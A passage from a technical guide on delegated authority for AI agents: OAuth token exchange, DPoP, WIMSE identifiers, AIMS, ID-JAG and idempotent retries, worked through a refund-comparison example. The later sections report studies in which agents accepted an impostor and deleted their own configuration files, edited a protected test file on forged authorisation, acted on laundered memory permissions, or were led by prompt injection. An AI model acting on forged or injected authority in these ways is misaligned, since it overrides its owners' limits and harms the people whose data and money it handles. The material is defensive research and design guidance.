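3. Microsoft returns a genuine, signed reply containing the attacker's own issuer and subject, along with the victim's email address.
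4. The application searches for the address, finds the victim's account and opens it to the attacker.

The victim did not need a Microsoft account, because some applications merged any two logins that shared an address. The signature was valid. An application that looked up accounts by issuer and subject would have found no match and treated the attacker as a new user.

Descope tried the attack on hundreds of websites and applications and found "quite a few" vulnerable, but didn't give an exact number. One of the vulnerable applications was a design tool with millions of monthly users. Two companies that provide login services to other applications also merged accounts without further checks, and both fixed the problem within days of hearing about it. Microsoft had already told developers in its documentation not to use the email address as an identifier. It then strengthened that guidance.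 By default, it now also omits unverified addresses from its replies to applications registered after June 2023. Older applications may still receive them, and developers can turn the protection off.

Some applications still had the flaw after it was disclosed. In 2025, Woodruff, chief identity architect at the security company Semperis, reported on tests that began in late 2024. The Semperis team reviewed all 1,017 OpenID Connect applications in Microsoft's gallery, found 104 that allowed self-registration, and could take over a test account in 9 of those. In October and November 2025, the team tested 38 more applications and found the flaw in 2 of them. Woodruff puts the combined rate at roughly 8% (11 of 142).

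That percentage applies only to the applications Semperis could test, which it chose partly because anyone could open an account, so it is not a reliable rate for business software as a whole. Woodruff accepts that nobody can know the total. But the tests show that some developers were still using the address two years after a public warning.

The victim's employer can do little about it, because the attacker logs in through a different directory, where the employer's multifactor login and access rules don't apply. One of the two applications found in late 2025 had permission to read and send its users' mail, and the Semperis team used it to send messages as their test victim. An agent platform that stored connected accounts under an email address would carry the same risk. An attacker who took over Ana's account could start runs with her as the principal and use every ledger she had connected.

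### SPIFFE and WIMSE identifiers for software

Ana and Ben get their identifiers from a login service, but an agent usually needs another source. An agent is a kind of workload, which is the engineering term for a program that runs for a particular purpose. SPIFFE, an established standard for identifying workloads, uses identifiers of the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The trust domain is the organisation, department or environment that issues the identifier, and the path identifies the workload within it. These correspond roughly to the issuer and subject of a person's login.

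The path can be descriptive, such as "payments/mysql", or a random string whose meaning only the issuer can look up. Operators choose their own trust domain names, and no central body registers them, so two organisations could choose the same one. The standard recommends including an internet domain name that the operator owns.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is preparing a broader format through its working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) keeps SPIFFE's structure but allows other prefixes, so every SPIFFE identifier is valid in the new format, but not every identifier in the new format is a valid SPIFFE identifier. In July 2026, Rosomakho and Salowey asked whether the working group was ready to begin its last call, a final round of comments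 before the group passes a draft on.

The WIMSE draft is less strict than OpenID Connect about reassigning identifiers. Under the draft, an issuer should not give one workload's identifier to another unless the trust domain's policy explicitly provides for this. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that reusing an old identifier for something unrelated can give it the old holder's privileges or confuse an audit trail. A company that files grants under WIMSE identifiers should therefore prohibit reassignment in its own policy.

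The draft also requires systems to compare the complete identifier, since the same path can exist in two trust domains. It advises against treating identifiers as equivalent because they begin with the same characters, unless a policy specifies it. Suppose the ledger system admitted any agent whose path began with "finance/". Anyone able to create an agent in that folder could then give it access to the ledgers, and moving an agent to another folder would silently remove its access. Channels whose permissions depend on a pattern in their names have the same weakness.

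### The Workload Authorization Grant

In August 2026 an IETF draft went further and prohibited reading permissions from an agent's identifier. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) starts with platforms that host many agents for each customer, perhaps one for each channel or code repository. The employee who creates an agent usually has no right to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Carleton argues that companies therefore give all their agents one shared credential, so the receiving system cannot identify which agent took which action.

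Carleton's design divides an agent's identity into three parts:

- an issuer, with a separate one for each customer of the platform;
- an agent identifier that is opaque, immutable, unique within that issuer and never reassigned;
- claims that carry everything else, such as the agent's display name, groups and roles.

Renaming an agent must not change its identifier. A rule for one particular agent must match the complete identifier exactly, and the system must not parse the identifier or look for patterns in it when deciding on access. Permissions come from a table that the receiving system's administrator controls. For example, the table might allow agents in the group "support-eng" to read support tickets. Belonging to the group gives an agent no permission until the administrator adds such a rule.

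Each customer's separate issuer matters because once an administrator approves an issuer, the authorization server accepts new agents from it without registering them. If two customers shared an issuer, every authorization server would have to use other claims to determine which customer a new agent belonged to, and a mistake could give one company's agent access to another's data.

Some cloud services cannot support the whole design because their access rules can check only the subject and intended recipient of a request, not groups or roles. Partly to address this, Carleton recommends a WIMSE identifier that has an opaque path and contains the customer's trust domain. He lists the rest of the problem as open.

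The draft covers only agents that act for themselves. When an agent acts for a person, as it does for Ana, Carleton expects existing delegation methods to identify the agent as the actor, but leaves the details to later documents. He works at Anthropic but presents the draft as an early personal proposal, not the company's position. Several sections are still placeholders. The rules for identifiers are already useful for designing a grant, but the rest could change, so it isn't yet a safe basis for a product.

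### Agent types, agent instances and runs

"The refund agent" could mean a type, an instance or a run. The type is the design that a company installs in several departments. An instance is one installed agent, such as the one the finance team set up in March with its own configuration and memory. A run is one period of work by that agent, such as the four minutes it ran on Monday. If a log uses one identifier for all three, readers cannot tell whether a fault lies in the design, in the finance team's settings or in something that happened on Monday.

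The standards leave part of this choice to the builder. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one WIMSE identifier for each agent, but that identifier can refer to a single running copy or to a group of copies that a company treats as the same workload. If the finance agent runs as five identical copies on a busy Monday, one identifier for all five is reasonable, because they have the same permissions and the run identifier separates their work. Finance and sales should have different agent identifiers even if they install the same type of agent, because Ana's grant is for only one of them.

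One example in the WIMSE draft puts a fingerprint of the program's code in the identifier's path, so every update produces a new identifier. This lets a receiving system accept only a particular version, but it also means that a grant made to the old identifier no longer applies after an update. If Ana lends her access to the finance agent and is happy for it to be updated routinely, the identifier should stay the same and the run's record should list the version separately.

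An agent's identifier should also be separate from the credentials it logs in with. Auth0's *Agents as Principal*, documentation for a product in early access, describes an agent identifier that stays the same across access tokens and logs. The agent logs in through one or more client accounts, perhaps one for each region, so an administrator can change an account without making the agent look like a new one. The agent's identifier appears as the subject when it works for itself, and as the actor when it works for a user, who is then the subject. In the refund comparison, this would put Ana and the agent service in different fields.

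### GitHub's identifiers and its rule for re-runs

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has dealt with many of these problems in GitHub Actions, its service for running automated workflows such as testing a program whenever somebody changes its code. A workflow is similar to a task, and GitHub distinguishes a run from an attempt. When someone restarts a run, it keeps its ID and its attempt number goes up by one.

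GitHub gives a workflow both the username and the numeric account ID of whoever started it. In 2023, GitHub added numeric IDs for the person, the repository and the repository's owner to the tokens that a workflow presents to cloud services (*OpenID Connect token now supports more claims for configuring granular cloud access*). But the subject, the part of the token that many cloud access rules check, still contained names by default. For a repository called my-repo owned by octocat, the subject began `repo:octocat/my-repo`. If octocat gave up the name, a stranger could register it, create another my-repo and obtain tokens with the same subject. A cloud service that still trusted the original repository would then accept the stranger's tokens.

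In April, GitHub (2026) announced a subject format that adds the permanent numbers to the names, as in `repo:octocat-123456/my-repo-456789`. Repositories created after 18 June 2026 use it automatically, and owners of older ones can opt in. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes how the hyphen nearly made the change ineffective. GitHub names can contain hyphens, so an account named octocat-123456 could, under the old format, produce the same subject as octocat under the new one. GitHub replaced the hyphen with an @ sign in June. A company designing its own records can avoid this problem by keeping the name and the number in separate fields.

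GitHub also had to decide whose privileges apply when one person starts a run and another repeats it. Until 2022, it used the privileges of whoever started the re-run. The same run could therefore succeed for one colleague and fail for another, or gain access because an administrator had re-run it to help. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced that re-runs would use the privileges of the person who started the original run, while still showing who had started the re-run. GitHub's current documentation, *Re-running workflows and jobs*, gives the same rule. Anyone with write permission may repeat a run up to 50 times within 30 days, and each re-run uses the same version of the code.

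Under GitHub's rule, Ana remains the principal in the refund comparison if Ben clicks "retry", and an administrator cannot widen the run's access by rerunning it.

The rule has a drawback: a colleague with fewer privileges can start work that runs under someone else's. GitHub limits this by re-running the same code, although the results can still differ if something outside the code has changed. An agent is less predictable because the model may choose different actions on the second attempt. The limits in Ana's grant therefore have to apply to every attempt, and the system should check that her rights are still current.

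### One run, three attempts and one effect

On Monday the dispatching software starts run r-4107 of task t-58, with Ana as principal and Ben as beneficiary. It takes three attempts.

| Attempt | What happens | Reports Ben has received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads North and East, but the West ledger does not respond | 0 |
| 2 | The agent finishes, and the delivery service puts Ben's version in his folder, but its confirmation never reaches the dispatching software | 1 |
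| 3 | The status page still shows a failure, so Ben clicks "retry", and the dispatching software sends the report again | 1 |

Ben still has one report after the third attempt because the delivery is idempotent, which means that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. The dispatching software attaches a key to the delivery, made up of the run's identifier and the step's name, such as "r-4107, deliver to u-20e8". The delivery service stores the key with the report. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the original confirmation and delivers nothing.

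The key has to contain the run's identifier because Ana authorised one delivery for each run. If it contained the attempt number, attempts 2 and 3 would have different keys and Ben would receive two reports. If it contained only the task's identifier, the service would treat next Monday's key as a repeat and Ben would never get that week's comparison.

An agent's model may word the report differently on each attempt, or read figures that have changed since the last one. The dispatching software should therefore save the finished report from attempt 2 and resend that copy instead of asking the model for a new one. If the delivery service receives a key it has seen before, but with different content, it should refuse the delivery and alert someone. Otherwise the log could record the third attempt as successful even though Ben never saw its report.

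The service must save the key and the report in a single operation. If it delivered the report first and crashed before saving the key, the next attempt would deliver a duplicate. It must also keep each key for as long as anyone can retry the run. If Ben could retry a run for 30 days but the service deleted its keys after one day, clicking "retry" in the third week would send him a second copy.

The keys matter most for steps that send, pay or change something, since reading a ledger twice does little harm. A missing key might only produce a duplicate report, but in a task that pays refunds, it could lead the agent to pay the same customer 200 euros twice.

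### What an identifier cannot prove

Anyone who has seen Ana's identifier can copy it. If a message to the agent contains "principal: u-7c41", the message shows only that its author knew the string. Rosomakho and Salowey therefore require systems to treat a workload identifier as authenticated only when it comes from a credential they have verified cryptographically. Kasselman and colleagues also require proof that the agent presenting an identifier controls it. In practice the identifier usually travels inside a signed token or certificate. If two organisations choose the same SPIFFE trust domain name, each will still reject the other's documents because they have different signing keys.

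A verified identifier may establish less than a reader of the log assumes. SPIFFE can show which container, or packaged program, is running but, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out, not which model is running inside it. Someone could replace the finance agent's model without invalidating the agent's identifier or signature, so the run's record needs a separate entry for the model version.

An identifier for the party that started a run may also reveal little about who caused it. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, warns developers not to judge a GitHub workflow's safety by who triggered it. An attacker may be able to get a trusted bot to make a change that starts the workflow, and GitHub will then correctly record that the bot triggered it. Similarly, if the agent service starts a run after reading an instruction hidden in a customer's refund request, the log will correctly identify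 the service as the requester, even though the customer wrote the instruction.

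## Putting the delegation into a credential bound to the task

Anyone can copy Ana's identifier, so the ledger system needs stronger evidence before it opens three ledgers to an agent. An access token signed by the authorization server can provide that evidence. For the refund comparison, the token should identify Ana as the source of the authority and the agent as the party using it, and limit the agent to task t-58 and run r-4107.

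OAuth 2.0 has an extension for producing such a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how software can exchange one token for another at an authorization server. The IETF has published the extension as RFC 8693, so it is more settled than the current drafts on agents.

### Token exchange in four steps

Suppose Ana logs in on Monday morning and starts the comparison herself. The agent service then obtains its token as follows:

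1. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies Ana as the person the agent will act for.
2. In the same request it sends an actor token, which identifies the agent, and it names the ledger system as the place where it will use the result.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether company policy allows the delegation.
4. If so, the server issues a new token for the ledger system. It also reports how long the token lasts and whether it granted less access than the agent service asked for.

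The tokens in this example are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format in which the issuer signs a list of named statements, or claims. Ana's subject token might contain the following, with short names in place of the web addresses that real issuers use:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-login",
  "sub": "u-7c41",
  "may_act": {
    "iss": "agent-platform",
    "sub": "a-93bd"
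  },
  "exp": 1796029500
}
```

The company's login service is also its authorization server, so it appears both as the issuer (`iss`) and as the audience (`aud`), the service that should accept the token. The `may_act` claim identifies the agent as eligible to act for Ana. It doesn't specify what the agent may do, so it contains no list of ledgers. In step 3, the server can compare `may_act` with the actor token and refuse any other agent.

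The standard leaves most of step 3 to the operator. The server must validate the tokens, but no rule requires the new token to allow less than the old one, so the company has to include the calculation of effective authority in its own policy. For this run, the server looks up Ana's grant for t-58, applies that calculation and issues a token for North, East and West only. The server should also require the agent service to authenticate itself because, as Jones and colleagues warn, skipping this check allows anyone with a stolen token to exchange it for others.

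After the exchange, nothing necessarily connects the two tokens. If an administrator cancels Ana's subject token a minute later, the agent's new token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

### The decoded token for Ana's run

The new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "u-7c41",
  "act": {
    "iss": "agent-platform",
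    "sub": "a-93bd"
  },
  "aud": "ledger-system",
  "scope": "ledger.read",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "ledger-task",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "ledgers": ["North", "East", "West"],
      "task": "t-58",
      "run": "r-4107"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1796029200,
  "exp": 1796029800,
  "jti": "tok-0193",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-agent-key" }
}
```

Six of these claims do most of the work in an ordinary delegation token.

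| Claim | Meaning | In Ana's run |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The subject, whose authority the token carries | Ana |
| `act` | The actor now using that authority | The finance agent |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | The ledger system; any other service should refuse it |
| `scope` | The kind of access, in terms the receiving service defines | Reading ledgers, but not approving refunds |
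| `exp` | The time after which the token is no longer valid | Ten minutes after the issue time in `iat` |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token | tok-0193, which a second token for the same run would not share |

The token no longer contains `may_act` because the server has approved the delegation, which `act` now records. `act` lists a separate issuer for the agent because the agent's identifier comes from the agent platform, not the login service. Only identity information belongs in `act`, so an expiry time there would have no effect on the token. If another agent had passed on the work, `act` could also list that earlier actor, but only as history.

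The agent service should request a separate token for each service it uses. Under the standard, listing several services and scopes in one request means requesting every scope at every service. The run needs only to read ledgers and write to Ben's folder. If the agent service requested one token with "read" and "write" for both the ledger system and the delivery service, that token would also cover writing to the ledgers and reading the folder.

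### Impersonation tokens and tokens for the agent itself

An impersonation token would also name Ana, but it would not show the ledger system that an agent was acting for her. A token for the agent alone would be valid too, but it would not identify Ana.

| | Agent acting for Ana | Agent impersonating Ana | Agent acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | Ana | The agent |
| `act` | The agent | Absent | Absent |
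| Whose rights the ledger system can look up | Ana's and the agent's | Ana's | The agent's |
| What an auditor sees | The agent read West for Ana | Ana read West | The agent read West |

Jones and colleagues note that a server can still narrow an impersonation token by limiting its scope or lifetime, or by allowing only one use. A token with "ledger.read" as its only scope could not be used to approve a refund. But if the authorization server included refund approval by mistake, the ledger system could not catch the error, because the token would identify only Ana.

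A company can issue impersonation tokens without meaning to. If the agent service sends only a subject token, the standard provides no way to express delegation in the result. Even if the service also sends an actor token, the authorization server decides whether to include `act`. Whoever sets up the exchange should therefore decode a real token and check that it identifies the agent. If a token is opaque, meaning the ledger system cannot read it directly, the ledger system can request the same information from the authorization server through a procedure called introspection.

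An agent acting for itself does not need a token exchange. It authenticates with its own credentials and requests a token directly, for example to check overnight that all 8 of its ledgers are reachable. If it used that token for the refund comparison, the ledger system would have no record that Ana had delegated any authority to the agent.

### Tying the token to one task and one run

A scope such as "ledger.read" does not specify which ledgers the agent may read. The company could create a scope for each ledger, but scopes are plain words and become awkward when a limit includes an amount, a date or a combination of conditions. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a parameter called `authorization_details` for finer limits. It holds a list of entries, each with a type that determines which other fields it can contain. A payment entry, for example,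 can state the amount, the currency and the account to pay.

The token for Ana's run uses "ledger-task", a type the company defined itself. Its entry lists the three ledgers, the task and the run. The ledger system has to support this type and enforce each field, since a limit that no service checks has no effect. The company also has to decide how the entry combines with "ledger.read". The safe rule is that a request must satisfy both.

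The dispatching software should fill in the entry from the approved task template. In their draft on agent authorization, Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's assignment a "mission", usually written in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to turn it into specific access requests but don't specify how. If the model did this planning, it could turn "compare refunds across regions" into a request for all 8 ledgers. The authorization server should compare any such request with the template and grant access only to the 3 ledgers listed there.

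A run identifier in the token lets the ledger system link each request to r-4107. It also lets the system refuse requests after that run ends, provided the system checks the run's current status with the dispatching software. Without that check, if the run takes four minutes and the token lasts ten, the token remains usable for six minutes after the run ends.

Shortening the token's lifetime reduces this gap, but a slow run may then need several tokens, each with its own `jti` and `exp` but the same run identifier. If the dispatching software retries the run, it would also get a new token with that run identifier, because the authorization server can then check Ana's current rights before issuing it.

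### Proof that the agent holds the key

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, so a thief could use a stolen one in the ledger system until it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* ties the token to a pair of cryptographic keys instead. The agent service signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and other systems check the signature with the public key.

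When the agent service requests the token, it attaches its public key and a signed proof. The authorization server puts a hash of the key, which serves as a fingerprint, into the token's `cnf` claim. The agent service then signs a new proof for each request to the ledger system. The proof contains:

- the request's method, such as GET or POST;
- the address, without anything after a question mark;
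- the time and a unique identifier for the proof;
- a hash of the access token.

The ledger system checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in `cnf` and confirms that the other details match the request. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot create a valid proof without the private key. A copied proof works only for the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the ledger system accepts it. If the ledger system records the proofs it has seen, it can also reject the copy.

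The proof does not cover the request's body or the part of the address after a question mark. If the agent names the region in the body, a compromised proxy could change North to East and the proof would still be valid. The token would still limit the request to three ledgers. In a task that pays refunds, however, the proxy could change 200 euros to 2,000 unless the token stated a maximum.

Fett and colleagues left the request body out of what DPoP signs to keep the protocol simple. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body, but that protection ends wherever a proxy decrypts the traffic. Kasselman and colleagues list an alternative from the IETF's WIMSE group in which the agent also signs a digest of the body, so that the receiving system can detect a change. The extra work is easier to justify for paying refunds or delivering reports than for reading a ledger.

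DPoP also does not protect against an agent that makes the wrong request. If an instruction hidden in a document leads the model to ask for East's ledger, the agent service will sign the request and the proof will be genuine. An attacker who can run code inside the agent service can also make it sign requests. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

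A ledger system that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Before relying on the protection, the company should send a valid token without a proof and confirm that the ledger system rejects it.

### The AIMS framework

Kasselman and colleagues combine OAuth, workload identifiers and related standards into a framework called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The WIMSE group adopted their draft in 2026, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has since replaced the original. The July version describes AIMS as a set of functions rather than a product, and a company may divide them among several systems.

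The framework starts with the agent's identifier and adds a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. A provisioning service issues and renews the credential after checking details such as the agent's software and the environment it runs in. The agent uses the credential to authenticate itself and then to obtain authorization. A service can reduce or withdraw access while the agent is working, based on monitoring. The draft leaves the company to write its own access policy and decide how to measure compliance.

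AIMS uses OAuth's authorization code flow to get a person's initial approval. Ana logs in at the authorization server and approves the access, and the agent service receives a code that it exchanges for a token. The agent service never handles her password. It must keep its credentials away from the language model so that a hidden instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

Later approvals have to go through the authorization server too. If Ana clicks "Accept" in a chat window, AIMS does not let the agent treat the click alone as authorization. The authorization server could instead send a request to her phone and grant access once she approves. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this does not fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a run.

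IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, argues that agents present "an assembly gap", in which most of the needed standards exist but do not yet fit together consistently. AIMS puts Ana in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, a claim that identifies the software that requested the token, whereas RFC 8693 puts the agent in `act`. A ledger system that looks only for `act` would wrongly treat an AIMS token as impersonation. And if a company registers its whole agent platform as one client, `client_id` identifies the platform, not the finance agent.

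*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the same problem across several kinds of token and proposes a common way to represent the actor. Until the IETF settles on a standard, the company should agree with the operator of each receiving system on which claim identifies the agent. The company can include both claims in the token if their meanings are clear.

### When another organisation controls the ledger

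The exchange so far assumes one authorization server. Suppose an outside supplier hosts the West ledger and issues its own access tokens. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe an arrangement, ID-JAG for short, that works if the supplier already accepts logins from Ana's company:

1. Ana logs in to the agent application through her company's login service, which gives the application a signed statement of her identity.
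2. The application exchanges that statement for an ID-JAG, a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
3. The application authenticates itself to the supplier and presents the grant.
4. The supplier applies its own policy and, if it agrees, issues an access token for West.

Ana does not have to approve the access again at the supplier, but the supplier can still refuse or narrow it. The supplier's server must check that it is the only audience named in the grant and that `client_id` matches the application presenting the grant. The application cannot reuse the grant at a third company.

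The grant can include `authorization_details`, which the company and the supplier can agree to use to identify the task and run. The access token that the supplier issues in return for the grant can outlast it. In one of the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes and the token lasts a day. The application may also present the same grant again for another access token while the grant is still valid. If the company wants West's access to end with the run, it has to arrange a short token lifetime with the supplier.

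Identifying Ana at the supplier can bring back the email problem that nOAuth exploited. The draft recommends including her email address, the supplier's own identifier for her, or both, partly so the supplier can find or create her account, but the supplier's identifier is safer than the email address.

ID-JAG also does not reliably identify the agent. The `act` claim is optional, and although the application may send an actor token, the draft does not define how the login service should process it. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could combine a valid token for Ana with one for an unrelated actor and so overstate that actor's authority. The supplier should not rely on `act` until both sides agree how to verify it.

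The OAuth working group has adopted the proposal, but the version that Parecki and colleagues published in May 2026 expired on 22 November. Drafts normally expire after six months, so this does not mean that the group has abandoned the work. Builders can check the IETF's page for a newer version.

### Which parties each protocol can name

Token exchange, AIMS and ID-JAG all distinguish the source of authority from the software, at least when the optional claims are present. Two other protocols add another person.

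| Protocol | Source of authority | Software | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Subject, in `sub` | Actor, in `act` | None |
| AIMS | User or system, in `sub` | Agent, in `client_id` | None |
| ID-JAG | User, in `sub` | Client, in `client_id`, with an optional actor in `act` | None |
| UMA 2.0 | Resource owner | Client | Requesting party |
| GNAP | Resource owner | Client instance | End user |

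User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 is an extension of OAuth that lets one person share a resource with another. The Kantara Initiative, an identity standards body, published it in 2018. The resource owner sets the conditions in advance, and the requesting party later uses a client to seek access. The authorization server may request information about the requesting party before deciding whether the owner's conditions allow access.

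If UMA were used for the East ledger, with Ana as the resource owner and Ben as the requesting party, a successful request would give Ben's client access to the ledger. But Ana has agreed only to send him a report. UMA would fit better after the run, with Ben as the requesting party for his finished version.

GNAP, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol, became an IETF standard in 2024 as RFC 9635. It separates the resource owner, who can approve access, from the end user, who operates the client software. If Ben asks for the comparison in a chat application, he is the end user, and the authorization server can seek approval from Ana as the resource owner. But if Ana requests the comparison for Ben, she fills both roles and Ben has no role in the protocol. GNAP's end user is therefore closer to the requester than to the beneficiary.

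### Where to record the beneficiary

None of the claims in token exchange, DPoP, AIMS or ID-JAG identifies the person who will receive the outcome of a run. The public register of JWT claims contains a destination claim, `dest`, but it belongs to a scheme for signing telephone calls and identifies the party someone is calling. The `aud` claim identifies the system that should accept the token, so the ledger system should reject a token whose audience is Ben.

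A company can name the recipient more safely in an `authorization_details` entry than in a new top-level JWT claim called "beneficiary". The entry's type can require a recipient, and the company can make the delivery service reject any type it does not support. Services normally ignore JWT claims they do not recognise, so a delivery service that nobody had updated to check "beneficiary" might accept the token and send the report anywhere.

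The recipient belongs in the token for the delivery service. The ledger system does not need Ben's identity to decide whether Ana and the agent may read West, and Jones and colleagues advise putting only the necessary data in a token. The delivery token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "u-7c41",
  "act": {
    "iss": "agent-platform",
    "sub": "a-93bd"
  },
  "aud": "delivery-service",
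  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "report-delivery",
      "actions": ["deliver"],
      "recipient": {
        "iss": "company-login",
        "sub": "u-20e8"
      },
      "task": "t-58",
      "run": "r-4107"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1796029200,
  "exp": 1796029800,
  "jti": "tok-0194",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-agent-key" }
}
```

Ana remains the token's subject because the agent is releasing information under her authority. Ben is named only to limit where the report may go. The `sub` inside `recipient` identifies him within the login service but does not make him the token's subject. The company defined the `recipient` field itself, so it and its delivery service have to agree on what the field means.

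Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model address the report to an outside account. The delivery service compares that address with the recipient in the token and refuses the request. It also refuses if a proxy changes the recipient in the request's body. DPoP does not cover the body, but the new recipient would not match the token, and the proxy cannot change the token without invalidating the authorization server's signature. The proxy could still alter the report, so the agent service should also sign a digest of the contents.

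Putting Ben in the top-level `sub` would make him the source of authority. If the ledger system looked up his rights, it would allow only North's rows and the comparison would fail. If it accepted the token's list of ledgers without checking his rights, the run would succeed, but the log would show East's ledger opened under the authority of someone not allowed to see it, with no sign that Ana had agreed. If Ana later lost access to East, the next run might still go ahead, because the system would be checking Ben rather than her.

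## Checking authority outside the model

The tokens for Ana's run limit the agent only if a component other than the model checks them at every request. Suppose that during run r-4107 the agent asks the ledger system to approve a refund of 200 euros and adds a note, "Ana approved this". The model, which wrote the note, may have read the claim in a customer's message, inferred it from a chat, carried it over from an outdated memory file, or made it up because the refund would finish the job. The note would look the same whether or not Ana had approved the refund.

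An agent's own log also can't prove that every message it sent was authorized, because the agent can leave messages out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes two possible worlds with identical logs. In one, every message the agent sent had a valid grant. In the other, the agent sent an extra message without a grant and didn't log it. A gateway that independently recorded every message would reveal the extra one, and an auditor could then look for its grant.

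### The confused deputy

Giving authority to a program that takes input from other people was dangerous before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

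The compiler had authority from both its user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not supply it as the output file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

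An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it can mistake the data it reads for instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies Hardy's idea to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. The review describes this content as borrowing the user's authority. If a customer's message in the West ledger tells the agent to open a fourth ledger, South, the agent will send that request with Ana's genuine token. The review therefore calls for a check at every use of a tool, covering both whose authority is available and whether the content behind the request is allowed to use it.

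The company can adapt Hardy's remedy to the refund comparison. The dispatching software gives the run three read-only references, one each for North, East and West, and the model chooses among them. Writing "South" in a request then has no effect. The model can still misuse the three references, so the company also needs to limit what the run can do with the data afterwards.

### How false authority enters a run

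In an early 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who administered it, but other people could also talk to it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. One researcher, who claimed to be short of time, obtained the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine messages unrelated to that researcher.

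Another researcher changed their Discord display name to match an owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared the permanent user ID and rejected the impostor. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels, and software outside the model would have compared it every time.

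Asking for confirmation did not help when the person who made the request was also the one who confirmed it. One agent was about to reset its email set-up at a non-owner's request when it asked for confirmation, and the same non-owner gave it. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures happen, so they did not estimate how often. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

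Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested forged permission on more recent models. Zhang gave three of them seven software-repair tasks that they could not complete without editing a protected test file. Some agents read that another agent had edited the file, with or without being punished for it. Others read a message claiming that someone in charge had authorised the edit. Only the forged authorization led to forbidden edits:

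- GPT-5.6 Sol edited the file in 2 of 7 attempts when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none when its tools were more restrictive.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash edited it in 1 of 5 attempts under one set of instructions, then reversed the edit.
- Claude Fable 5.1 never edited it.

The groups are too small to give reliable rates, but they do show that some recent models will treat an unverified message as permission.

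False authority can also outlast the conversation where it started. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives an example in which a help-desk agent investigating an employee's failed login reads a log entry from an outside address. The entry claims that the employee is a verified administrator, so the agent grants the employee administrator rights and saves the new status in its memory. In a later session, the agent reads that note and trusts the employee's requests.

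Memory can produce the same result without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had one model turn a company's history of permissions into a memory file. A second model received only that file and a request. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee, then narrowed the permission to lunches. An accounting record, which could not change permissions, later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model added refreshments to the buyer's permission in the memory file, and the second placed an order that nobody had authorised.

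Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers and two as executors, the models that act on the memory. When writers updated structured records a little at a time, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When the memory contained a false permission, executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. On average, executors carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests when the memory had been built incrementally, and 0.8% when the writer had read the whole history at once.

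Telling the writers to record only permissions from an authorised approver cut unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance tasks but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity tasks. Rebuilding the memory from the full history worked better, although later updates could corrupt it again. For the refund comparison, looking up Ana's grant in the grant record at each request is safer than relying on what the agent remembers about it.

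### Agents that overreach to finish a job

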